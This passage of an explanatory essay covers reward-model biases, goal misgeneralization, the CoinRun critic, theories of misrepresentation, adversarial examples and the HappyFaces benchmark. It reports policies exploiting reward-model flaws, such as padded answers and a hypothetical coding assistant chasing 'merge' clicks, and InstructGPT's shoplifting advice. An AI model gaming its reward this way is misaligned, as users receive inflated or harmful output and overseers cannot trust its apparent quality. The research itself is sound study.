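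The reward models chose the flattering answer about as often as people did. The language models that served as judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the source of these tendencies in 2,500 of the reward models' training comparisons. People had picked the answer with a structured format 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had it, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one used it. On the rewritten pairs, the features correlated on average at +0.36 with a reward model's choices but at −0.12 with people's. This fits the idea that the models exaggerated a modest pattern in their data, though the people who judged the rewritten pairs may also have had different tastes from those who supplied the training comparisons.

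Reward models can be biased for or against longer answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. They used a correct answer of about 170 words, a wrong answer of similar length, and a wordy version of the correct answer that averaged 477 words. An older model did no better than chance at telling the two shorter answers apart, but it usually scored the wordy correct answer above the wrong one. Several newer models were more likely to reject a correct answer if it was wordy. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

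All five models also favored confident answers. When a correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, the models tended to score the confident one higher, though one would want the opposite.

Some of these biases were easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues found a direction in each model's internal activity that separated wordy answers from concise ones, and subtracted it before the final score. This narrowed the gap between the wordy and concise versions without making the models worse at judging the concise ones. The models therefore already contained the information needed for a better judgment, much as the bird classifier did before its last layer was retrained. The same method worked for expressions of uncertainty, but was much less effective against sycophancy and a bias toward the writing styles of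 particular language models.

Whether longer answers tend to be preferred also depends on the data. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) report in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* that the preferred answer is the longer one in 56% to 59% of pairs in three helpfulness datasets, but in only 34% to 43% of pairs in three harmlessness datasets. A reward model that learned to favor length from one of the helpfulness sets would do worse than chance on the harmlessness sets if it relied on that rule.

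Le and colleagues tested a milder change, from one dataset to another within the same category. Even with the original labels, reward models tested on a dataset they weren't trained on were on average 5.22 percentage points less accurate than models trained on that dataset. Shortcuts may account for only part of this modest loss, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, the style of their answers and who or what judged them. If the judges applied different standards, a reward model could learn one dataset's standards perfectly and still be less accurate on another.

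Removing one bias can also expose another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model on a reward model's scores, with and without an added penalty for long answers. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the language model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right, though its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change. In the earlier illustration, if the scores also included a few undeserved points for a confident tone, a length penalty would offset the undeserved points for length but not those for tone.

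This experiment involved one policy and one reward model, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Lamparth and colleagues also prove, more generally, that no score calculated on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the bias elsewhere or went too far, even if the testers know the true reward. To tell the difference, researchers have to look at the answers a system produces when it optimizes the corrected scores. Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published attempts at correction, and none reported enough evidence of this kind.

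### The CoinRun critic

A system that learns from a scorer doesn't always learn the scorer's rule. CoinRun is a rare case where the two can be compared, because Langosco and colleagues trained their agent as two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses which buttons to press. The critic estimates from the screen how much reward is still to come, and training uses these estimates to measure whether the actor's choices turned out better or worse than expected. The critic presses no buttons, so it is non-agentic in the same sense as a reward model.

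The researchers examined the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the game, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The high estimates for level ends without a coin are wrong, since the coin is the only source of reward. Ignoring a coin in the middle of a level is less clearly an error, because the critic is meant to predict what this actor will collect, and this actor usually runs past the coin.

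The critic and the actor learned different rules, as the wall at the end of the level shows. The critic gave its highest estimates when the character was touching the wall, but the actor always went through it and kept going, which was the evidence described earlier that it had learned to move right. An actor that maximized the critic's estimates would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. In training, the level ended at the coin beside the wall, so neither part had learned anything about what lay beyond.

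The actor and the critic both learned from correct rewards, and each learned its own substitute for the coin. So a policy doesn't necessarily learn the same rule as the model that scores it. But the actor was partly independent of the critic, because it also learned from the actual rewards and didn't use the critic while playing. A policy trained with a reward model usually has no other source of information about what people want.

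### One error with two names

The padded answer in the earlier illustration can be an example of goal misgeneralization or of a faulty reward, depending on which model is being judged. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two by how the unwanted behavior scores on the measure used in training. Suppose people correctly prefer the perfect 200-word answer, which scores 7, to the worthless 1,000-word one, which scores 10.

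| Model | Measure used in training | Result for the padded answer | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Loss on people's comparisons | Loss of 3.05, very poor | Misgeneralization despite correct feedback |
| Policy | Reward model's score | 10 points instead of 7, very good | Faulty reward |

The reward model assigns only a 5% probability to people preferring the better answer. Its loss would have been high if this comparison had been in its training data. The policy, by contrast, is doing what its training rewarded.

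Shah and colleagues distinguish between the ideal objective, which the designers have in mind, the design objective, which they actually use to build the system, and the revealed objective, which best describes what the system does. A gap between the ideal and design objectives is a specification problem, and a gap between the design and revealed objectives is goal misgeneralization. When developers train a policy on a reward model, the reward model's revealed objective becomes the policy's design objective. Goal misgeneralization in the reward model therefore becomes a specification problem for the policy.

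Other researchers draw compatible distinctions between reward model errors and goal misgeneralization. Tien and colleagues distinguish reward misidentification from goal misgeneralization because the latter assumes the true reward was available throughout the agent's training. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses "reward confusion" for a reward model's reliance on misleading correlations, and says goal misgeneralization can occur when an agent makes the same kind of mistake.

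The answer also depends on what counts as one system. Shah and colleagues treat their flight-booking program as a single system that misgeneralized. Someone could equally divide it into a scorer that learned the wrong weights and a booking routine that received a faulty reward. Likewise, a reward model and its policy together form a system that learned from people's comparisons, and the padded answers are that system's misgeneralization.

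Distinguishing the reward model from the policy matters because the remedies differ. New comparisons that include padded answers would correct the reward model, whereas further training of the policy on the old scores would only make the padding worse. A policy can also develop an error of its own, even if the reward model is accurate. Shah and colleagues imagine a programming assistant that learns from programmers' comparisons, through a reward model, and comes to pursue clicks on the "merge" button instead of useful code. To locate such a fault, developers would need to know how the reward model scores the unwanted behavior.

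### InstructGPT and the missing judgments

All of this assumes that the raters' comparisons were correct, which is hard to check for InstructGPT's advice on stealing from a grocery store. The raters were told to put helpfulness first, but that doesn't establish how they judged answers like this one. In a private exchange with Shah and colleagues, one of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the rewards for informative answers to harmful questions were probably quite noisy, with some raters favoring such answers and others opposing them.

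The source of the failure depends on whether the raters would have preferred a polite refusal to the advice. If they would have, their standards were sound but training failed to carry them over to this question, and the fault could be in the reward model or the policy. If they would have preferred the advice, the feedback itself was faulty.

The developer's guess suggests a third possibility, that the result could come partly from noisy feedback and partly from misgeneralization, with no clear line between them. If 60% of raters would choose the refusal and 40% the advice, the scores that best fit their judgments put the refusal ahead by only 0.41 points. In the earlier illustration, 41 extra words would cancel that lead, and the advice was long and detailed. Shah and colleagues leave the case open, which seems right, because settling it would require judgments that the raters may never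 have made.

### Whether a scorer has a goal or only supplies one

A reward model is in one way easier to describe as having a goal than the cow classifier, because its scores are supposed to express which outcomes are better, and a ranking of outcomes is much of what people mean by a preference. If a reward model ranked answers by length after training on correct comparisons, and light tuning could fix this, it would also meet the wide definition, just as a classifier that detects snow does.

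In another way, the case for saying that a reward model has a goal is weaker than it is for a classifier. A classifier at least returns the label with the highest score, whereas a reward model returns only the score. Nothing in it favors high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones. Someone who wanted to find a chatbot's worst answers could use the same reward model and keep the answers with the lowest scores. The length bonus would then lead them to pick short answers. The model's weights would be the same in both cases, so they can't determine on their own whether it is "for" long answers or against them.

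The reward model supplies a standard for judging answers, including the mistaken bonus for length. A single line of code that picks the highest score turns the reward model and a text generator into a system that seeks out long answers. One might object that it would be strange for that line to contain the goal. The line contains almost none of the goal's detail, but a goal requires both a standard and something that acts on it.

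It is therefore more accurate to say that a reward model supplies a goal. Its errors deserve more attention than its test accuracy might suggest, because a policy in training gets more reward whenever it happens on an answer that the reward model overrates, and so learns to produce more such answers. An image classifier's inputs, such as a photograph of a cow on a beach, don't change in response to its weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues conclude that a reward model used to train another model has to generalize well in the worst case, not just on average.

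## Wrong goal, wrong concept or wrong belief

A reward model's scores rank outcomes, so it is natural to ask what the model favors, but the cow classifier only labels photographs. Suppose it relies on the ground and labels a camel in a meadow "cow". This error could be described in three ways. The classifier might have the wrong goal, which is to find grass, and have met it. It might have the wrong concept, so that its category "cow" covers grassy scenes. Or it might have the usual concept of a cow but the wrong belief that one is present.

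All these descriptions predict the same label for every photograph, so no test set can show which is right. They differ on whether the classifier failed by its own standard. If it aims at grass, or if its category covers grass, it succeeded at something its developers didn't intend, whereas a false judgment would mean it failed at the task they intended.

### Which way a label is supposed to fit

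Philosophers often separate beliefs from goals by their direction of fit. Beliefs should match the world, so someone who finds a mismatch ought to change the belief, whereas a mismatch between a goal and the world is a reason to act. Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in his purchase, but if the detective then writes "butter", that mistake is in the notes.

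A classifier's label, like the detective's notes, is supposed to match the world. If a classifier labels a camel "cow", developers correct the label. Training also adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to the correct labels. So "false belief" describes the error more naturally than "wrong goal", if the classifier has anything like beliefs. Having outputs that should match the world isn't enough to show that it does, since the same is true of a thermometer, and few people think thermometers have beliefs.

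Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking how a system learned. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of agency. For Dretske, a system acts if one of its internal states correlates with a feature of the environment, the system learns to produce an output when in that state, and the correlation helps explain the learning. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets these conditions. So does AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, if it learns to answer "panda" whenever it enters a state that correlates with pictures of pandas. Butlin concludes that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet, and that AlexNet has a function, as a heart does, but doesn't pursue a goal.

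Butlin therefore requires the learning process to be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that it must use information about how outputs affect later inputs and promote good results over a series of steps. Reinforcement learning can do this by passing credit for a reward back to the earlier moves that made it possible. A classifier's training only compares each output with the correct label for that input. Learning from rewards isn't enough by itself. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best is not generally an agent in Butlin's sense, because its choices don't change the situation it faces next.

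On this account, whether a system has a goal depends on how it was trained. The coin agent would keep its goal after developers stopped training it, but a network that learned to copy the agent from labelled examples would have no goal. The two networks would behave identically, yet only the coin agent would have the wrong goal, which is a problem for anyone who wants the term to help predict behavior. Butlin also says he wants to vindicate the impression that image classifiers and spam filters aren't agents. Readers who don't share that impression have less reason to accept the account.

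### When a label is also a decision

One reply is that some labels trigger actions as well as describe inputs. If a mail program deletes whatever its filter labels as spam, a legitimate message that is wrongly labeled gets deleted.

Such a decision can combine an estimate with a threshold. If deleting an honest message is nine times as bad as delivering a spam message, deletion makes sense only when the probability of spam is above 90%. Suppose 95% of the training messages with links were spam, so the filter gives any message with a link a 95% probability of being spam and deletes it. Later, honest people start sharing documents by link, and the share of these messages that is spam falls to 64%. The threshold still reflects what the developers want, but the filter's estimate is now wrong, and this false belief leads it to delete messages it should deliver.

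Another filter might correctly estimate 64% and still delete the message because its threshold is 60%, which would be right only if losing an honest message were just one and a half times as bad as receiving spam. Its fault would be in how it weighs the two errors. Both filters delete every message with a link. If a filter decides to delete a message without computing a probability, there may be no fact about which fault it has.

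The training labels can help distinguish a wrong goal from a wrong belief. If people marked each message as spam or honest, the labels record facts about the messages, which the filter is meant to match. If the data recorded which messages users chose to delete, the labels express what users want done. A filter that learned from those choices and deletes a newsletter its owner enjoys has acted against the owner's wishes. This is closer to having a wrong goal, although one could still call it a false prediction of what the owner would choose. The reply is therefore right that a label can be a decision, but a harmful decision can still come from a false estimate.

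### How a representation can be false

If labeling the camel "cow" is a false judgment, "cow" must mean cow even when a camel causes the label. Philosophers call this kind of error misrepresentation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who sees a crumpled newspaper blowing down the street as a cat. A theory of content has to explain why this person misperceives the newspaper as a cat rather than accurately perceiving something cat-like.

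The simplest theory is that an internal state means whatever causes it. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) illustrate the problem with a brain state that dogs normally cause. If a horse in poor light causes the same state, the state should count as a mistake. But horses in poor light are then among its causes, so the theory allows it to mean "dog or horse in poor light", which would make it correct in both cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Jerry Fodor gave this difficulty its best-known name, the disjunction problem, in a 1984 paper.

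If a classifier relies on the ground, green fields cause it to output "cow" whether they contain a cow, a camel or no animal. On the simple causal theory, "cow" then means something like "green ground", so the label on the camel is true and the classifier has an odd category but no false beliefs. The same problem arose with objectives, because no model could fail if any objective that fit its behavior counted as its own. *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner, 2021) quotes Dretske's warning that if a system has no definite function, one can always clear it of error by changing what it is supposed to indicate.

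*Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) makes a related distinction between information, which is always true, and representation, which may be false. A rock can carry information about temperature just as a thermometer does, but only the thermometer seems to have the function of representing it. Similarly, the label "cow" always carries the information that the ground is green, but whether the label is ever false depends on what it is for.

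An appeal to function leads to a second form of the problem, which philosophers usually illustrate with a frog. The frog snaps at any small dark moving thing, and in its natural surroundings most such things are flies. Evolution may have selected the frog's visual system for locating flies. Alternatively, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* explain, evolution may have selected it for locating black dots, because snapping at black dots gets the frog flies. If the frog snaps at a lead pellet flicked past it by an experimenter, it has made a mistake on the first hypothesis but seen correctly on the second. The cow classifier is in the same position, because green ground nearly always came with a cow during its training.

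### What "cow" means to the classifier

The philosophers Sober, Shapiro and Roche point out in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning* that if a belief means whatever it positively correlates with, it can still sometimes be false. In the earlier example where 95% of animals stood on their usual ground, the grass rule's output "cow" has a correlation of 0.9 with cows and 1 with grass. The output could therefore mean "cow" and be false 5% of the time, but if it means whatever it correlates with most strongly, it means "grass" and is never false.

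Buckner says Dretske's theory faces a similar dilemma. In its early version, a state indicates only what it correlates with perfectly during learning. In the example, this gives "cow" the definite meaning "green ground", since 5% of the animals that received the label were camels. But it does not allow for mistakes during learning, which real learners make all the time. Dretske was aware of this difficulty by 1986, and his later version accepts weaker correlations, but then the meaning is no longer definite. If a bird learns to catch flies, the state that controls its pecking correlates to some degree with houseflies, flies, prey and small dark moving specks, and the rewards that shaped the behavior correlate with all of them.

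Selection-based theories, also called teleosemantics, hold that a state means what selection gave it the function of indicating. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) extends this to neural networks by treating training as artificial selection, in which a set of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the loss. It also notes that mutations in evolution are random, while training adjusts weights in the direction of lower loss. In principle, developers could record every photograph and every adjustment, which would be a far more complete history than biologists have for the frog.

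Even a complete record of training might not settle which feature training selected for. If every cow stood on grass and every camel on sand, training strengthened the response to green ground because green ground went with the label "cow". The record fits equally well with saying that training selected a detector of green ground or that it selected a way of finding cows by their ground. Fodor thought this problem was general. Shapiro (1992), in *Darwin and Disjunction*, quotes his remark that "piling on the teleology just doesn't help with the disjunction problem". *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), which adapts teleosemantics to AI, also reports Fodor's objection.

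Exceptions in the training data help settle what the classifier's label "cow" means. Labelling a camel on grass "cow" raised the loss, while giving a cow on sand the same label would have lowered it. Training therefore rewarded labels that matched the animal, even though the classifier used the ground to choose them. This favors reading "cow" as meaning cow, which makes the label on the camel false. If there were no exceptions, a defender of this reading could still appeal to the developers' intentions. Landau and Keren describe a theory by the philosopher Nicholas Shea in which functions can come from learning and design as well as evolution. The people who labelled the photographs would have written "camel" for a camel on grass if they had seen one.

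In consumer-based theories, a signal's meaning depends on how its receivers respond to it. *Teleosemantics*, a chapter in *How Biology Shapes Philosophy*, uses the example of monkeys that run into trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. The first call means "leopard" because running into a tree is the right response to a leopard. The consumers of a classifier's label are the people or programs that use it. If a farmer uses the label to count cattle, "cow" means cow and the label on the camel is false. The same label means something like "grassland", and is true, if a mapping program uses it to find pasture.

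The table applies these theories to the camel in the meadow.

| Basis of meaning | What "cow" means | Label on the camel |
|---|---|---|
| Present causes | Green ground | True |
| Selection, no exceptions in training | Cow or green ground | Undetermined |
| Selection, with exceptions | Probably cow | Probably false |
| Developers' design | Cow | False |
| Use for counting cattle | Cow | False |
| Use for finding pasture | Grassland | True |

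None of the rows refers to a goal of finding grass. The theories disagree about whether the classifier has an odd concept or a false belief. Under the consumer-based theory, the answer depends on how people use the classifier, much as it did for goals under the narrow definition. If people use the classifier to find cows and its training data includes at least a few exceptions, most of the reasons favor a false belief.

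Different parts of the classifier might also represent different things. Buckner mentions a proposal that some of the indeterminacy comes from confusing the functions of an animal's parts, such as cells that detect edges, with those of the whole animal. An internal feature of the classifier might correctly represent green ground, while the final label falsely represents a cow. The error would then lie in the step from the feature to the label, as when a person sees a field clearly but wrongly infers that the animal in it is a cow. This fits the experiments in which retraining only the last layer corrected many of a bird classifier's mistakes.

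Buckner's own theory is forward-looking. On this theory, a representation is about whatever the learner reliably brings it into better contact with as the learner responds to its own prediction errors. During training on data with exceptions, each correction pushes "cow" a little closer to cows, so the label on the camel would also be false. But Buckner has in mind whole agents that can detect their own mistakes. A classifier gets information about its mistakes only from labels that people supply, and it gets none after training. He also suggests that more modest contents, tied to appearances, suit inflexible learners such as frogs, which are still more flexible than a trained classifier.

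These theories also assume that the system has representations. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleosemantics explains which content a state has within a system that already uses its states as representations, but not how a system comes to use them that way. Researchers also disagree about how to tell whether a system has representations. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes a 2023 proposal by Harding that, among other requirements, a pattern of activity in a language network must carry information that the network uses and be capable of misrepresenting to count as a representation. The paper rejects the misrepresentation requirement, partly because misrepresentation on its own doesn't explain a system's failures. If that is right, a network's response to green ground could be a representation even if it could never be false.

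### Adversarial examples that use real patterns

Researchers can test the same question with adversarial examples, the slightly altered images that Langosco and colleagues used to show how hard it is to separate lost capability from an unintended rule. In a well-known case, a network that correctly labelled a picture of a panda labelled it "gibbon" after a change that people can't see. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that such changes often add faint patterns that really do predict the wrong label's class in ordinary images, so the error may not be plain incompetence.

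"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, scaled to average zero. With two classes, written *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive after an adversary alters each image, within a small allowed range, to lower *y* × *f*(*x*) as much as possible. Ordinary training rewards useful features whether or not they are robust, so it doesn't favor an animal's ears over an invisible pattern that predicts the label equally well.

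Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such patterns are useful on their own. They altered training images slightly so that a standard network assigned them to a different class, then labeled each image with that class. To a person, the resulting dataset seems full of mistakes, such as dogs labeled "cat". They trained new networks on these images and tested them on ordinary, correctly labeled images. In one version they chose the new classes at random, and in another they moved every image of a given class to the same new class.

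| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original, correctly labelled | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

If the fixed rule relabels every dog as a "cat", a network that relied on visible features would learn to label ordinary dogs as cats. The new networks nevertheless scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, where guessing would score about 10%. They must therefore have learned patterns that people don't notice and that help to identify ordinary images.

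In a reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built images that kept mostly the features used by a network trained to resist alterations. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way was accurate and fairly hard to fool. They concluded that the vulnerability comes partly from the data, not only from the training method.

On this account, the network that answered "gibbon" may have competently detected a pattern that goes with gibbons. Its category "gibbon" would include that pattern, just as the cow classifier's category may include grass. But unlike grass, which misleads the classifier whenever someone photographs a cow on a beach, the faint patterns still work on ordinary test images and fail mainly when someone deliberately alters an image. A developer who cared only about ordinary images would have no reason to call these patterns shortcuts.

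Gabriel Goh found that a little of the accuracy in the random version of the experiment could come from visible features that leaked into the altered images. This objection applies less to the fixed-rule version, because its visible features point to the wrong answer. Eric Wallace argued that the new networks were only copying the original one, which had learned from correct labels and was then used to choose the alterations. Ilyas and colleagues accepted the comparison but replied that the new networks could have received information this way only through features that people can't see.

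Not all adversarial examples use such features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't, and that a new network can't learn to classify ordinary images from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one set of weights. An adversarial bug is a better example of incompetence than the patterns Ilyas and colleagues found, although both produce the same kind of wrong label.

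Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether the patterns are useful beyond supervised classification. They trained networks on images that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, using ordinary supervised training and three methods that learn without labels, for example by filling in missing patches. They then measured how accurately a simple classifier could label images using what each network had learned, and divided that by the accuracy it reached when the network was trained the same way on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest result across the four methods was 79.1% for robust features and 30.7% for non-robust ones.

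Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning. That is a good reason not to treat these features as general knowledge about images, but they still predict the labels, which is all that supervised training rewards. Li and colleagues also found that the robust features gave little protection under other training methods or against stronger attacks, which weakens the claim that the vulnerability comes from the data.

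Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, suggests that some of these patterns may be artefacts, which are systematic patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world, rather than real properties of the objects or random noise. For example, the pitch of a train's horn changes as the train passes. This misleads a listener who thinks the horn itself has changed, but someone who understands the effect can use it to work out the train's speed. Similarly, a network's "gibbon" pattern might be reliable evidence in some conditions and misleading in others, and nobody can tell which until they know where the pattern comes from.

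Buckner connects this to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before a certain time or blue after it. Every emerald examined before that time is both green and grue, so the evidence alone can't explain why people expect later ones to be green. Goodman thought only established habits of classification favored "green". W. V. Quine replied that evolution had shaped people to notice features worth tracking. Similarly, training photographs in which every cow stands on grass fit both "cow" and "animal on grass". A classifier doesn't share the human history that makes "cow" the obvious choice, so calling its concept wrong means comparing it with the concept its users need.

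### Faces that say HAPPY

In the cow example, everyone knows that the developers wanted to detect cows. The AI safety company Aligned AI built a dataset, HappyFaces, in which even a person couldn't tell what the task is from the labelled examples. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* explains that every smiling face in the labelled part has the word "HAPPY" written across it, and every unsmiling face has "SAD", so the task could be to recognize expressions or to read text. A classifier that labels a smiling face marked "SAD" as sad is right if the developers wanted a text reader and wrong if they wanted an emotion detector.

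The benchmark is part of the company's work on concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept or goal from a narrow training situation to new ones. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on this at Aligned AI, discussed it in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). An algorithm should produce both an expression classifier and a text classifier, then ask a person which one was meant. To learn both classifiers, it also receives unlabelled images, some of which combine a smile with "SAD" or an unsmiling face with "HAPPY". The lower the share of these conflicting images, called the mix rate, the less evidence the algorithm has that expression and text can conflict.

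The score is the average accuracy of the two classifiers on images with all four combinations in equal numbers. An algorithm could score 0.75 by, for example, using a text reader for both jobs, since it would get every question about text right and half of the questions about expressions. DivDis, an existing algorithm from a paper on learning from data that don't specify the task, could produce two classifiers but tended to work best when the mix rate was around 50%. Aligned AI reported that its own method, which it had not yet published, scored 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and averaged 0.903 over mix rates from 0% to 30%.

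HappyFaces separates a wrong belief from a wrong concept more clearly than the cow example does. An algorithm with both classifiers can correctly report that a face is smiling and that the text says "SAD". It has no false belief about the picture, yet it can't know which label the developers want. The person's answer settles what the label means, so the answer applies to every later image as well. The benchmark's paper describes the possible error as a mistake about the algorithm's goal, but the uncertainty is at least as well described as uncertainty about what "happy" refers to.

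A commenter on the benchmark objected that the problem is really clustering, or sorting unlabelled data into groups. An algorithm could sort the images into four groups, one for each combination of face and text, and use the labelled images to identify the two groups in which face and text agree. The other two groups can be assigned to "happy" and "sad" in two ways, which give the two classifiers. No step requires the algorithm to have or consider a goal. The commenter didn't expect this simple version to win, because the initial sorting ignores some of the information in the labels, and suggested clustering methods that use that information.

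Aligned AI replied that it intended the benchmark as a toy model of a monitoring tool. The tool would warn engineers who know their subject if features that occurred together during their model's training stopped doing so in use. This is a sensible purpose, but it doesn't answer the objection, since a clustering algorithm could do the same job. The objection undermines the idea that success on HappyFaces shows progress on something specific to goals.

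The benchmark is also easier than most real cases because its designers chose two features and told participants how many classifiers to produce. The same commenter noted that a system prepared for every possible split might need more than two classifiers. *Alignment can improve generalisation through more robustly doing what a human wants* reports that a later method, ACE, could separate smiles from frowns when each came with a bar of a different color, even though the color was much easier to learn. For photographs of cows, the candidate features would include the ground, the light, the season, the camera angle and combinations of these. A person would then have to choose between classifiers whose differences might be hard to see.
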